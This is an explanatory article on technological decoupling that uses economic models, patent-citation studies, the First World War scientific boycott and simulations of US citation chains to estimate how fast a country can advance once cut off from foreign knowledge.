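# Technological Decoupling and How Fast a Country Can Advance Alone

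## What it means for a country to advance alone

Technological decoupling is a lasting reduction in the exchange of knowledge, goods, people or money between countries, whether it results from government policy or other causes. It raises the question of how far and how fast a country can keep improving its technology with less help from others, or none.

Suppose a technically strong country, with good universities and a broad range of industries, loses all contact with the rest of the world. What it can still build depends on how long it has been cut off. After five years, it still runs largely on machines it bought before the break and on what its engineers already knew. After ten, much of the imported equipment has worn out or needs parts that nobody at home makes. After thirty, most of its working engineers have trained since the break, and nearly everything in use was made at home. A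 country might do well at five years and badly at thirty, or the reverse if it uses the time to replace what it lost.

### Frontier, pace and lag

The *frontier* is the best performance anyone in the world has reached in a given technology. A country's *pace* is how fast its own best technology improves, whatever others are doing. Its *lag* is how many years after the leader it reaches a given level of performance.

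A country's pace can increase while its lag grows, if the leader is still faster. In an invented example, the leading country doubles the performance of its chips every two years. A second country starts two years behind and speeds up from one doubling every four years to one every three.

| Performance (start = 1) | Leader gets there in year | Second country gets there in year | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
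| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 16 | 8 | 14 | 6 |

The second country has raised its pace by a third, but its lag has tripled. The effort still helped, since at the old pace the lag would have reached ten years by the last row. Conversely, if the leader stalls, a follower can slow down and still close the gap. Whether a country is still advancing and whether it is keeping up are therefore separate questions, and an embargo can fail by one test while succeeding by the other.

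### Decoupling, autarky, de-risking and self-reliance

Decoupling comes in degrees, and the extreme is *autarky*, in which nothing crosses the border. *DHL Global Connectedness Tracker* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) combines 14 kinds of trade, capital, information and people flows into an index on which 0% means that nothing crosses national borders and 100% means that borders and distance no longer matter. The projected level for 2025 is 25%, close to the record, so most economic life is domestic even in an open world. Autarky can still be damaging, because the lack of a part that accounts for a tiny share of a machine's cost can stop the machine. Figures on shares of value don't capture this dependence.

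*De-risking* means reducing only the dependence that a rival could exploit and leaving other exchange alone. It describes recent world trade better than decoupling does. By Altman and Bastian's count, only 4–6% of global goods trade, new foreign investment projects and cross-border mergers shifted away from geopolitical rivals over the past decade, and trade moved more towards neutral countries than towards close allies. The United States and China came close to a more drastic break in April 2025, when tariffs reached 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* calls that episode "uncontrolled decoupling". The two governments reached a truce in May.

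A policy of *self-reliance* aims to make a country able to do without foreigners, and a government may pursue that aim by learning as much as it can from them. In a 2010 decision on "strategic emerging industries", China's State Council promised to absorb foreign technologies while "making full use of global innovation resources". *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2022) quotes the decision and finds that the strategic emerging industries programme, launched in 2012, was associated with closer ties to US technology and less dependence on it. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) finds that by 2021 Chinese patents drew more on Chinese science than on American science, but China reached that point through decades of exchange.

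### Four flows and three causes

Four things flow between countries, and decoupling can stop any of them. The first is knowledge, in papers, patents, licences and designs. Much of it arrives as *knowledge spillover*, useful knowledge that reaches people who did not pay for its discovery. The second is goods, which include materials, components and machines. Some of these are *chokepoints*, inputs with very few suppliers and no ready substitute. The third is people, such as students, migrants and visiting engineers. The fourth is money and customers, meaning foreign investment and the sales abroad that help pay for *research effort* (the people, equipment and computing devoted to finding new ideas).

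The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) ranks trade as the main channel through which technological knowledge spreads, because firms use imported machines in production and take foreign products apart to see how they work. A ban on trade in machines therefore also blocks some knowledge, even if every journal and patent database stays open.

Which flows stop depends on who or what causes the break. When other countries impose restrictions, goods are affected most, because they pass through customs. An *export control*, a government rule that forbids or licenses the sale of a technology abroad, can block a shipment of chips but can do little about a published paper. Scientific co-authorship fits this pattern. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) tracked the share of China's papers that have foreign co-authors after 2018. The share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points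 in the fields that American research-security rules target, such as computer science, materials science and engineering, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. The study does not estimate the rules' effect, so the figures cannot prove that the rules failed, but they do show that collaboration continued where governments most wanted to limit it. The restricting countries may also keep buying the restricted country's exports.

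A country that withdraws chooses which foreign ties to cut. It can put tariffs on goods, refuse visas or screen out foreign investors, and still read foreign patents unless its government forbids that too. It is most vulnerable to losing foreign customers, because trading partners retaliate and withholding its own exports turns buyers away.

If other countries decline, nobody blocks exchange with the surviving country. It can still read the *idea stock*, the accumulated usable technical knowledge a country can draw on, and foreign engineers may be keener to move there. But fewer new discoveries arrive from abroad, suppliers close and customers grow poorer. The frontier also slows, so the country may advance slowly even with no lag behind the frontier, and a comparison only with other countries would make it seem to be doing very well.

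### Why access to knowledge is not enough

A country with access to foreign knowledge may still gain little from it if it lacks *absorptive capacity*, the ability to recognise, understand and use that knowledge. WIPO's researchers studied this ability through "breakthrough" inventions, which they identify by the first patent to combine two technical categories. They then checked how soon inventors in other countries patented something with the same combination. Within five years, inventors in the United States had reused 70% of the breakthroughs that originated in China. Inventors in China had reused less than 5% of the American ones in the same period, and took 20 years to reach 28%. WIPO interprets the gap as a difference in absorptive capacity. Some of the gap must reflect how much less China patented in the past, since a 20-year figure can only come from inventions at least 20 years old.

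*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down and that people learn through practice and from one another. One of the breakthroughs WIPO identifies is a mouse that Harvard patented in 1985 for cancer research. It combined two techniques, isolating genes and injecting material into animals. Anyone can read the patent, but learning to inject an embryo without killing it takes practice, usually alongside someone who already knows how. Such knowledge moves when people move, so limits on travel and migration can cut it off even when every written source remains available.

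Strong absorptive capacity lets a sealed country get more out of the foreign knowledge it already holds when the break comes. Its tacit knowledge is limited to what its own people can do, and it loses even that if they retire without successors.

### Measuring decoupling

Patents offer the most complete paper trail for knowledge, because each one lists earlier inventions on which it builds. Han and colleagues joined the records of the US and Chinese patent offices and calculated how readily patents in one country cite patents in the other, relative to citing those at home. They correct for the number of patents available to cite. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese patents in one year make 1,000 citations to a stock of 5 million US patents and 4,000 citations to a stock of 2 million Chinese ones. That is 200 citations per million US patents against 2,000 per million Chinese patents,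 a ratio of 0.10. Call this ratio *p*(China→US), and let the matching ratio for US patents, *p*(US→China), be 0.04. Two measures follow:

decoupling = 1 − [*p*(China→US) + *p*(US→China)] / 2 = 0.93

China's dependence = *p*(China→US) − *p*(US→China) = 0.06

Decoupling has the same value for both countries, ranging from 0, where patents cite foreign work as readily as domestic work, to 1, where neither country's patents ever cite the other's. Dependence is directional, and a positive value means that China relies on US technology more than the reverse. Han and colleagues illustrate decoupling with Covid-19 vaccines, where Sinovac used inactivated virus while Moderna and Pfizer took a separate technical path, messenger RNA. They illustrate dependence with 5G, where Huawei was among the leaders in the 2010s but relied on key chips made with US technology.

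Contrary to the usual account, they find that decoupling fell steadily from 2000, while China's dependence on US technology rose until 2009 and then declined. Chinese and US technology therefore continued to integrate even as China became less dependent. In the working paper, which has data to 2019, they note signs of a reversal from 2018 but consider the period too short to judge. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026), a later summary with data to 2021, still describes integration as rising steadily since 2000.

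The level of decoupling matters as much as the trend, though. It averaged 0.93 between the United States and China, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union. A slide presentation of the same work, Han, Jiang and Mei's *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2022), puts the whole change from 2000 to 2019 at 7.4% of the sample average. The United States and China integrated only slightly over these two decades, and each mostly cited its own work.

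In technical fields where China depended less on the United States, decoupling tended to be higher a year later. Where decoupling was higher, Chinese dependence tended to be greater two years after that. Han and colleagues suggest that firms that have caught up are able to separate, but then miss new technology at the frontier and have to import again. The statistics establish prediction but not causation, and two years is a short period for a question about decades. Still, we would expect this pattern if separation lengthens the lag.

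For artificial intelligence the evidence runs to 2023. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, applied the same ratios and found cross-border citation rising in both directions since about 2005. Chinese AI patents cite US work more intensively than other Chinese patents do; American AI patents cite Chinese work less intensively than other American patents do. (Fang and colleagues credit the earlier study with a rise and fall in integration. In the original, it is dependence that rises and falls.)

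Citations have well-known faults. Many inventions never become patents, applicants sometimes withhold citations for strategic reasons, and Han and colleagues warn that their measure does not cover supply chains. Other indicators need equal care. The share of US imports that comes directly from China dropped from 22% in 2017 to 9% in the first three quarters of 2025, but Altman and Bastian find no clear decline once they count Chinese content in goods from third countries. In science, the share of China's papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 23% in 2018 to 18% in 2025. Wagner's totals imply that the number of such papers still grew, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000 a year, and that their share fell because purely domestic output grew faster.

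In late 2026 the United States and China are only partly separated, and both countries have used export controls. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US government tightened control over remote use of advanced chips and imposed new licence requirements on chip sales to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that eight days later China extended a pause in its curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a Chinese airline agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, though a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said that retaliation remained possible.

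## How research effort sets the pace

A country that loses contact with foreign researchers has to rely on its own, so its pace depends on how much they can discover without help. Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, an equation that links research effort to growth in the stock of ideas. Charles Jones proposed the standard version in 1995. Economists can use it to estimate roughly how many years isolation would delay a country's progress.

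### The idea production function

The equation reads

dA/dt = c · L^a · A^(1−b)

*A* is the idea stock, and d*A*/d*t* is what researchers add to it in a year. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer *A* from its results, such as an economy's productivity or the number of transistors on a chip. *L* is research effort, measured as the number of researchers or as spending adjusted for prices. The constant *c* sets the scale and covers whatever makes research more or less productive in general.

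The exponent *a* gives the returns to adding researchers at one moment. If *a* = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year. If *a* = 0.5, they find only 1.4 times as many, perhaps because several teams are chasing the same result. The exponent *b* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. To see how it works, divide both sides by *A*:

growth rate of A = c · L^a · A^(−b)

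*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, uses this form with different letters and notes that economists have applied it to computing hardware, farming, medicine and whole economies. With *b* = 1, each doubling of the idea stock halves the percentage growth that a given research effort produces. With *b* = 0.2, a doubling cuts it by 13%. With *b* = 0, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model, past discoveries do not slow growth, and the growth rate rises in step with the number of researchers.

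When *b* is above zero, steady growth requires ever more research. If research effort grows at a rate *n*, the growth rate of the idea stock settles at *a* · *n* / *b*. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) states the same result for a whole economy, whose long-run growth equals the growth of research effort multiplied by the strength of increasing returns. Returns increase because ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea without using it up.

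### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Research spending in the United States has increased greatly while economic growth has stayed near 2% a year, which is hard to reconcile with *b* = 0. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied particular industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that rate takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

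That figure gives a rough value of *b*. An 18-fold rise over about 45 years is growth of 6.4% a year, and a doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, both compounded continuously. With *a* = 1, *b* is the first rate divided by the second, or about 0.2. The same calculation for the whole US economy gives a value above 1, since research spending there has grown faster than productivity. Ideas for better chips have become harder to find only slowly relative to how much chips have improved.

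Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same analysis to three decades of data from firms in China and Germany and found diminishing returns to research there, as in the United States. A large country advancing alone would therefore also need to keep increasing its research effort.

The most recent evidence counts against this interpretation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to the full register of private-sector employers in the United States. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017, as did two measures of patent quality. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also raised their sales per worker faster, and this link did not weaken. The decline was in the growth that firms' own patents do not account for. Fort and colleagues suggest this may be because firms now gain less from one another's ideas.

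This counts against a large *b* but is consistent with a small one. With *a* = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is *c* · *A*^(1−*b*). If *b* is below 1, this number keeps rising as the stock grows, and only the percentage growth per researcher falls. The value of 0.2 for chips is therefore compatible with more patents per dollar, but a value above 1 for the whole economy is not, unless the most important ideas are not patented, a possibility Fort and colleagues acknowledge. The number of years a country loses through isolation does not depend on who is right.

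### What isolation costs in years

Suppose a country with a share *s* of the world's research effort leaves a fully connected world. It keeps every idea that existed on that day, its research effort goes on growing at the old rate *n*, and *a* = 1. Moving everything that contains *A* to one side of the equation gives

A^(b−1) dA = c · L dt

The left side depends only on the starting and ending idea stock. Two groups of researchers that start with the same stock and reach the same higher one must therefore have put in the same number of researcher-years, whatever the value of *b*.

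In *T* years, a connected world that starts with effort *L*₀ puts in *L*₀(e^(*nT*) − 1)/*n* researcher-years. In *t* years, the isolated country puts in *s* times *L*₀(e^(*nt*) − 1)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the time *t* that the country needs for what the connected world does in *T* years:

e^(nt) = 1 + (e^(nT) − 1) / s

Suppose the country does 30% of world research (*s* = 0.3) and research effort grows by 4% a year. That is faster than the growth in US business research spending, which has tripled since 1977 by Fort and colleagues' measure, or roughly 3% a year, and slower than the 6.4% a year behind Moore's law. No real embargo stops every idea, so the table also shows a case in which a fraction *q* of new foreign ideas still reaches the country. Its effective share is then *s* + *q*(1 − *s*), or 0.65 when *q* = 0.5.

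| Years of joint progress | Years needed alone | Extra delay | Years needed if half of foreign ideas leak in | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 24.3 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 40.7 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 66.3 | 26.3 | 48.9 | 8.9 |
| 80 | 109.4 | 29.4 | 90.4 | 10.4 |

The delay grows quickly at first and then levels off, never exceeding ln(1/*s*)/*n*, which is 30 years here. By the thirtieth year, the country's own research effort is as large as the whole world's was on the day of the break, so from then on it can do everything the world would have done, 30 years later. It is somewhat ahead of that schedule because it also has the discoveries it made during those 30 years. If half of the foreign ideas leak in, the delays in the table shrink by between 65% and 74%.

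If the world had been growing steadily before the break, the country's rate of progress drops at once to 30% of what it was. It climbs back to 39% after 10 years and 76% after 50, and eventually returns to the old rate, but the country never makes up the lost years.

The outside world also advances more slowly, because it no longer gets the isolated country's ideas. With the remaining 70% of researchers, it needs 13.3 years to make progress that would have taken 10. The isolated country reaches the same level 11 years after the outside world. The table shows 14.3 years because it compares the isolated country with a world that never split.

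Although *b* does not affect the delay, it has a large effect on the gap in performance that the delay causes. Suppose two technologies were both growing steadily before the break, one with *b* = 0.2 and improving by 20% a year, the other with *b* = 2 and improving by 2%. After ten years, joint progress would have made the first 7.4 times better than at the start, while the isolated country would have made it 2.0 times better. The second would have improved by 22% with joint progress and by 7% in the isolated country. Customers might hardly notice the gap in the slower field, but in the faster one the isolated country's products would be obsolete.

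The ceiling depends heavily on *n*. It is 60 years if effort grows at 2% a year and 15 years if it grows at 8%, so the fast-growing inputs to AI need a separate calculation. If effort stops growing, there is no ceiling: ten years of joint progress take a country 33 years alone, twenty take 67, and so on. There are reasons to expect effort to grow more slowly in future. Jones attributes more than 50 years of unusually fast US growth to rising education, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research worldwide, and none of these trends can continue forever. In an earlier draft, Jones (2021) also considers forces that could make effort grow faster, including AI doing researchers' work and the talented people in China and India who were kept out of research because those countries were poor.

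### Duplication, talent and specialisation

The illustration assumes that 30% of the researchers find 30% of the ideas. If laboratories in different countries often do the same work, the world loses less by splitting up, because some of the lost work was duplicated anyway. In the formula, *s* becomes *s*^*a* and *n* becomes *a* · *n*. With *a* = 0.5, the isolated country needs 17 years to match ten years of joint progress, down from 24. The ceiling stays at 30 years, however, because duplication reduces the harm from losing foreign colleagues but also makes the later growth of the country's own research less productive.

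Some kinds of diminishing returns don't soften the loss in this way. Extra researchers may add little because the most talented people are already doing research. Eaton and Kortum (1995) build their model on this idea in *Engines of Growth*. A country's output of ideas depends on its number of researchers and on the size of the workforce it draws them from. If both are 30% of the world's, the country has 30% of the talent and produces 30% of the ideas, so the loss from isolation is as large as it is with *a* = 1.

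A government that has lost access to foreign ideas might move more of its own people into research, but in Eaton and Kortum's model this achieves almost nothing. They put the exponent on the number of researchers at 0.012, so doubling their number within the same workforce yields less than 1% more ideas. That seems too low to believe. Fort and colleagues find that among US firms, the corresponding exponent for patents and research spending rose from 0.26 to 0.48 between 1977 and 2016, so doubling spending now goes with about 40% more patents. This relation may not be causal, and it may not hold for countries. Even with an exponent of 0.48, a country that had lost 70% of its supply of new ideas would have to multiply its research effort by about 12 to replace them.

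Headcounts can also mislead because researchers differ in productivity. A country may have 30% of the world's researchers, but if they are on average two-thirds as productive as foreign ones, its effective share is 22%, and it needs 29 years alone to match ten years of joint progress. A country with unusually good laboratories has an effective share larger than its share of researchers. Better education can raise the effective share over time without adding researchers, but the formula leaves this out by holding *s* fixed.

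Specialisation probably slows a country further. An average share of 30% may consist of 60% in one field and 5% in another. On the same assumptions, ten years of joint progress then take 15 years in the strong field and 60 in the weak one. If a product needs both, as an advanced chip needs both circuit design and optics, the weak field determines when it arrives. This may be less of a problem for large research nations. *Technology and the Global Economy* (Eaton, 1999), which summarises several years' work with Kortum, reports that countries that do a lot of research tend to do it in all industries. But an industry is a broad category, and a country with a strong electronics industry may have nobody working on a particular lens or chemical.

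### Are foreign ideas as useful as domestic ones?

The formula also assumes that, before the break, a foreign discovery was worth as much to the country as a domestic one. If it was worth less, the country loses less from isolation. This is hard to test because there is little record of ideas moving between countries.

Eaton and Kortum used patent applications as evidence of how technology flows between countries. An inventor who wants protection in a foreign country must usually apply there and pay for fees, lawyers and translators. A French inventor will apply in Japan only if the invention has a good chance of being used there, so the number of French applications in Japan partly reflects the flow of technology from France to Japan. It also depends on the cost of applying, the size of the Japanese market and the strength of Japanese patent law, so a model has to separate these influences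 from the flow.

In the model, each new idea has a random quality and applies to one kind of input. It reaches every country after a delay that depends on the pair of countries, and producers there adopt it only if it is better than what they already use. A country that is behind therefore adopts a larger fraction of the ideas that reach it, which is how it catches up. In *International technology diffusion*, Eaton and Kortum (1999) fitted this kind of model to data on patents, productivity and research in the five leading research economies: the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They found that research done abroad is about two-thirds as potent as research done at home. They concluded that the world was about two-thirds of the way from technological autarky to free trade in ideas, and that the United States and Japan together drove at least two-thirds of growth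 in each of the five countries.

If foreign research is two-thirds as potent as domestic research, the connected country in the illustration was drawing on the equivalent of 77% of the world's ideas, with its own researchers supplying 30 points. Alone, it needs about 20 years, instead of 24, to match ten years of joint progress, and the maximum delay falls from 30 years to 23. If foreign research were only one-third as potent, matching those ten years would take about 16.

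The lower figure may be closer to the truth for the United States and China today. Eaton and Kortum studied five rich, allied countries in the late twentieth century. Han and colleagues' citation measure puts the United States and China much further apart than the United States and the European Union. Citations don't measure usefulness, but two countries that rarely cite each other's patents have probably been drawing less on each other's research, and so have less to lose from decoupling.

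In the earlier version of the work, Eaton and Kortum tested the effect of isolation by simulating manufacturing productivity from 1950 to 1990 twice, once with ideas spreading at the estimated speeds and once with no ideas crossing borders. They kept each country's research effort on its historical path. The table gives the results relative to actual US productivity in 1990, alongside each country's share of the five countries' researchers in 1988.

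| Country | Share of researchers | Level in 1950 | 1990, connected | 1990, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 46% | 0.35 | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| Japan | 32% | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Germany | 11% | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| France | 4% | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |

In Eaton and Kortum's simulations, after 40 years alone, the United States has the productivity it would have reached in about 1979 if it had stayed connected, a delay of some 11 years. Germany is where it would have been before 1960. Every country still advances, but even the largest loses a good deal, because over 40% of US growth in the period is attributed to foreign innovations. Isolating one country also hurts the others. When only Japan was isolated, US productivity in 1990 was about a tenth lower.

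The losses for Japan and the European countries are larger than a modern research power should expect. In 1950 these countries had not yet adopted many American methods, and in the simulation they lose access to those methods from the start. That makes the simulation a better fit for a country that is still catching up. The illustration lets the country keep everything already known, which is closer to the position of a country near the frontier.

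Coe and Helpman (1993), in *International R&D Spillovers*, approached the question through trade. They related the productivity of 22 countries to each country's own stock of past research and development (R&D) spending and to a foreign stock, which averaged its trade partners' stocks weighted by their shares of its imports. A country that bought 60% of its imports from Germany and 40% from France would have a foreign stock of 0.6 times the German stock plus 0.4 times the French one. Both the domestic and foreign stocks had large effects, and the foreign one mattered most for the smaller countries. About a quarter of the worldwide benefits of R&D in the seven largest economies went to their trade partners. The published version (1995) adds that foreign R&D helps a country more the more open it is to trade.

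Under this weighting, a merger between two countries can raise a third country's foreign stock even though nobody has discovered anything. If Germany and France each have a stock of 100, the country's foreign stock is 100. If they merged into one state with a stock of 200, the country's foreign stock would double. Lichtenberg and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, in *International R&D Spillovers: A Re-Examination*, judged the original formula "probably incorrect". They proposed an alternative that they found more accurate, and added foreign investment as a further channel. Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2009), in *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, confirmed the original study's main results with new estimates. Domestic and foreign stocks both still mattered after they allowed for differences in education. They also found that institutions such as patent protection affect how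 much a country gains from R&D abroad.

The two lines of research agree that foreign research matters but disagree on how it reaches other countries. *A Rising Tide Raises All Ships* (Eaton and Kortum, 1996) models the benefits of an innovation as able to spread either through trade or directly as ideas. In the 1999 summary, Eaton concludes that they spread mainly as ideas, because trade barriers are too high for goods to carry most new technology, except to some small countries close to its source. WIPO, by contrast, ranks trade as the main channel. For a country under embargo, the size of *q* depends on which channel matters more. If ideas spread mostly without trade, a ban on selling machines to the country leaves much of the flow intact, and the delay may be a few years. If they arrive mostly through imported machines, the same ban moves the country towards the table's column for working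 alone.

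## What is lost when foreign knowledge is cut off

Under the idea production function, missing a few years of foreign discoveries should hardly affect what researchers at home can do during those years, because those discoveries are a small part of the total stock of ideas. The First World War is the best test of this, because it split the world's leading scientists into two groups within weeks and kept them largely apart for over a decade.

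### A divided science, 1914–1926

The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries (chiefly Britain, France and later the United States) from those in the Central Powers (chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary). Before the war, German scientists had received more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, British scientists 20% and French scientists 15%, so each side lost contact with much of the best research. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept colleagues from the Central Powers out of international scientific bodies and most conferences until 1926.

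Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the separation partly from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on incoming journals. A German chemistry journal took 26 days to arrive before the First World War, about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in 1923. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but seven between 1915 and 1918. Organisers excluded Germans from all such meetings in 1919 and still excluded them from about half in 1925.

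Iaria and colleagues took papers published from 1905 to 1930 in 160 leading journals and sorted their references to recent work by where that work came from. After 1914, the share of these references going to the other camp fell by about 85%, relative to the share going to research at home. It seems that most scientists didn't know what the other side had recently found. If Allied scientists had been reading German papers and refusing to cite them, they should also have stopped citing older German papers, but citations to prewar foreign work did not fall. Judging by the wording of titles, papers from the two camps also became less alike in subject.

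The harder task was to find out whether this made scientists less productive. Some fields had depended much more than others on the enemy. In the United States before the war, 32% of biochemists' references to top research went to the other camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% of biologists'. If foreign knowledge matters, US biochemists should have suffered more than US biologists. Iaria and colleagues made this comparison across all fields and countries at once, using 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. In simplified form, they estimated

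papers per year = β · R · Post + scientist effect + year effect + other controls

*R* is the share of references in a scientist's field and country that went to the other camp's top research before the war. *Post* is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. The scientist effect removes lasting differences between individuals, and the year effect removes changes that affected everyone equally, such as the general wartime drop in publishing. β measures the extra change in output among scientists whose field and country had relied more on the enemy's research.

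Losing access to foreign research greatly reduced scientists' output. US biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with that of US biologists. Output fell by 55% among Italian physicists, who had relied unusually heavily on research from the other camp, relative to a field that had relied only on top research at home. In exposed fields such as US biochemistry, the already small chance of writing a paper worthy of a Nobel nomination fell to about zero.

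The effect eventually reached technology too. Iaria and colleagues listed new words that scientists introduced in paper titles and searched for them in US patents granted 15 to 30 years later. One such word was "magnetron", from a 1923 paper, which named a device that became central to radar and microwave ovens. Scientists in the exposed fields introduced fewer words that inventors later used.

### Why the top 1% mattered most

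Iaria and colleagues repeated the estimate for the top 1%, 3% and 5% of research, ranked by citations to date. For a given share of references, losing the top 1% did about twice as much damage as losing the top 3%, and more than four times as much as losing the top 5%. The top 1% received a little under half of scientists' references to the other camp's top 3%, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if the rest of the top 3% hardly mattered.

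In the earlier illustration of a leaky embargo, the isolated country still receives a fraction *q* of foreign ideas, and all ideas count equally. The wartime evidence suggests that a country could miss most foreign papers with little harm if it still got the right few. But those few are hard to identify at the time. The ranking relies on almost a century of later citations, so nobody in 1914 could have used it to decide which papers to smuggle in.

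Better scientists, those who had published more than the median before the war, also lost more. Their output fell 5 to 15 times as much in absolute terms as that of the rest. The less productive half lost more in percentage terms because they had published so little to begin with, but the absolute loss is what matters to a country that wants to stay at the frontier.

### Was it the isolation or the war?

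War harms science in ways unrelated to foreign journals. Students went to the front, and leading chemists went to work on poison gas. Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations one at a time. They compared scientists only within the same field, camp and year, for example British biologists with American ones in 1916. They adjusted for combat on a country's territory and for its war deaths. They matched more than 6,500 obituaries to their sample and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research were no more likely to die in the war. Dropping all chemists made little difference, and neither did counting only papers in journals from a scientist's own camp, which rules out rejection by enemy editors as the cause. The pattern also appears within the United States alone, where there was no fighting.

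The tests leave little doubt that there was a loss, but its size is not settled, and not every test is decisive. The break in the American data falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Scientists who had relied on research from allied foreign countries lost about half as much as those who had relied on research from the enemy, but for the top 1% of research the data do not clearly distinguish the two effects.

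The estimates show how much worse the exposed fields did than the others. They don't measure a country's total loss, because the year effect removes any loss that all scientists shared. As a rough guide, if isolation permanently made every scientist in a country with 30% of world research a third less productive, the country would produce as much as one with 20% and no such loss. In the earlier example, it would then need 31 years instead of 24 to match ten years of joint progress. A third is probably too high for a whole country, because US biochemistry was unusually exposed and the formula already includes some loss from a smaller stock of ideas.

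By 1930, four years after the boycott ended, the exposed scientists had still not caught up. The sample includes only scientists who already had posts in 1914, so it cannot show whether younger ones recovered sooner.

German and Austrian physicists led the quantum revolution of the 1920s despite their isolation. Much of the best research in their field was already German, and the theory predicts that isolation does the least harm in such fields. They also kept their links to neutral countries. In 1922 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr gave a series of lectures at Göttingen, which the young Werner Heisenberg attended.

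### Does the result hold when papers are online?

A physicist in an embargoed country can now download most foreign papers the day they appear instead of waiting 500 days for a journal, so a modern separation that leaves the internet open should do less harm than the boycott did. Iaria and colleagues argue that the main difficulty today is picking out the important work from millions of papers, and that people learn to do this mostly from leading scientists. Limits on visas, visits and doctoral study would still hinder that learning.

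Their data give some support to this view. French and British journals reached Harvard within two months throughout the war and its aftermath. Yet across the sample, the relative share of references to research from allied foreign countries fell by about half, although this estimate is less certain than the one for the enemy camp. A delay of a few weeks can hardly explain such a drop, so the loss of meetings and visits probably played a part.

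The wartime case cannot separate the value of reading foreign papers from the value of meeting the people who wrote them, because scientists lost both together. Online access also does not help with research that companies and governments never publish.

### How American patents depend on foreign science

The separation has not happened yet, so researchers have to estimate its effect. In *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*, Esposito (2026) did this by tracing chains of citations from basic research to patents. Each chain starts with a paper funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of basic research. Each later paper cites the one before it, and a patent cites the last paper. Esposito used the shortest chain from each NSF paper to any patent filed in the United States, Europe and Japan.

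Of about 500,000 well-cited NSF papers, 360,000 lead to a patent, usually in three steps and after about eight years. American scientists wrote 83% of the papers at the start of these paths, and American inventors hold 62% of the patents at the end. Foreigners wrote 56% of the papers in between. The gene-editing method CRISPR followed this kind of path. Researchers in the United States built catalogues of genomes, scientists in Spain, France and the Netherlands worked out much of the concept, partly while studying yogurt cultures, and Americans patented the editing technology.

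Esposito then simulated barriers at the US border by deleting citations that cross it in either direction. Suppose a path runs from an American paper to a French paper, then to another American paper and finally to an American patent. If the simulation deletes the link between the first American paper and the French one, the first paper may still connect to the patent by another path, perhaps through four American papers, or the connection may be lost. Esposito repeated the simulation, giving every cross-border citation a 10% chance of deletion, then 20%, and so on up to 100%, which is scientific autarky.

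| Border-crossing citations deleted | Paths ending in US patents | Paths ending in foreign patents | US innovation productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −11% | −7% | −9% |
| 100% | −16% | −64% | −50% |

Productivity here means the number of paths that reach US patents, divided by the number of American papers in the middle of those paths. Americans now write 55% of those middle papers, and under autarky they would have to write all of them. That alone would cut productivity by 45%, even if no path became longer or disappeared. So most of the 50% drop comes from Americans having to replace research that foreigners now do at their own expense, not from each American scientist achieving half as much.

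Half-closed borders do much less harm by this measure, because most paths can still go around a missing link and American inventors can still use many foreign papers. But they cause over two-thirds of the full loss in the number of paths reaching US patents. A likely reason is that under autarky American ideas never leave, whereas with a half-closed border they can still go abroad but often don't come back.

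The outlook is worse for research already under way. Esposito estimated that about 100,000 NSF papers without a patent in 2021 would eventually lead to one. Under autarky, the number expected to reach US patents would fall from about 61,400 to 39,100, a loss of more than a third. About half of these lines of research were then being developed abroad, so closing the border would keep the results from reaching the US.

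The simulation probably exaggerates the loss, because it removes foreign contributions and lets nobody replace them. In reality, if a French laboratory's result were unavailable, an American laboratory might produce it a few years later, and a government could fund that work. The simulation also deletes links at random, so it is as likely to remove a link to an essential result as a passing mention. Scientists would presumably work hardest to keep the most important links.

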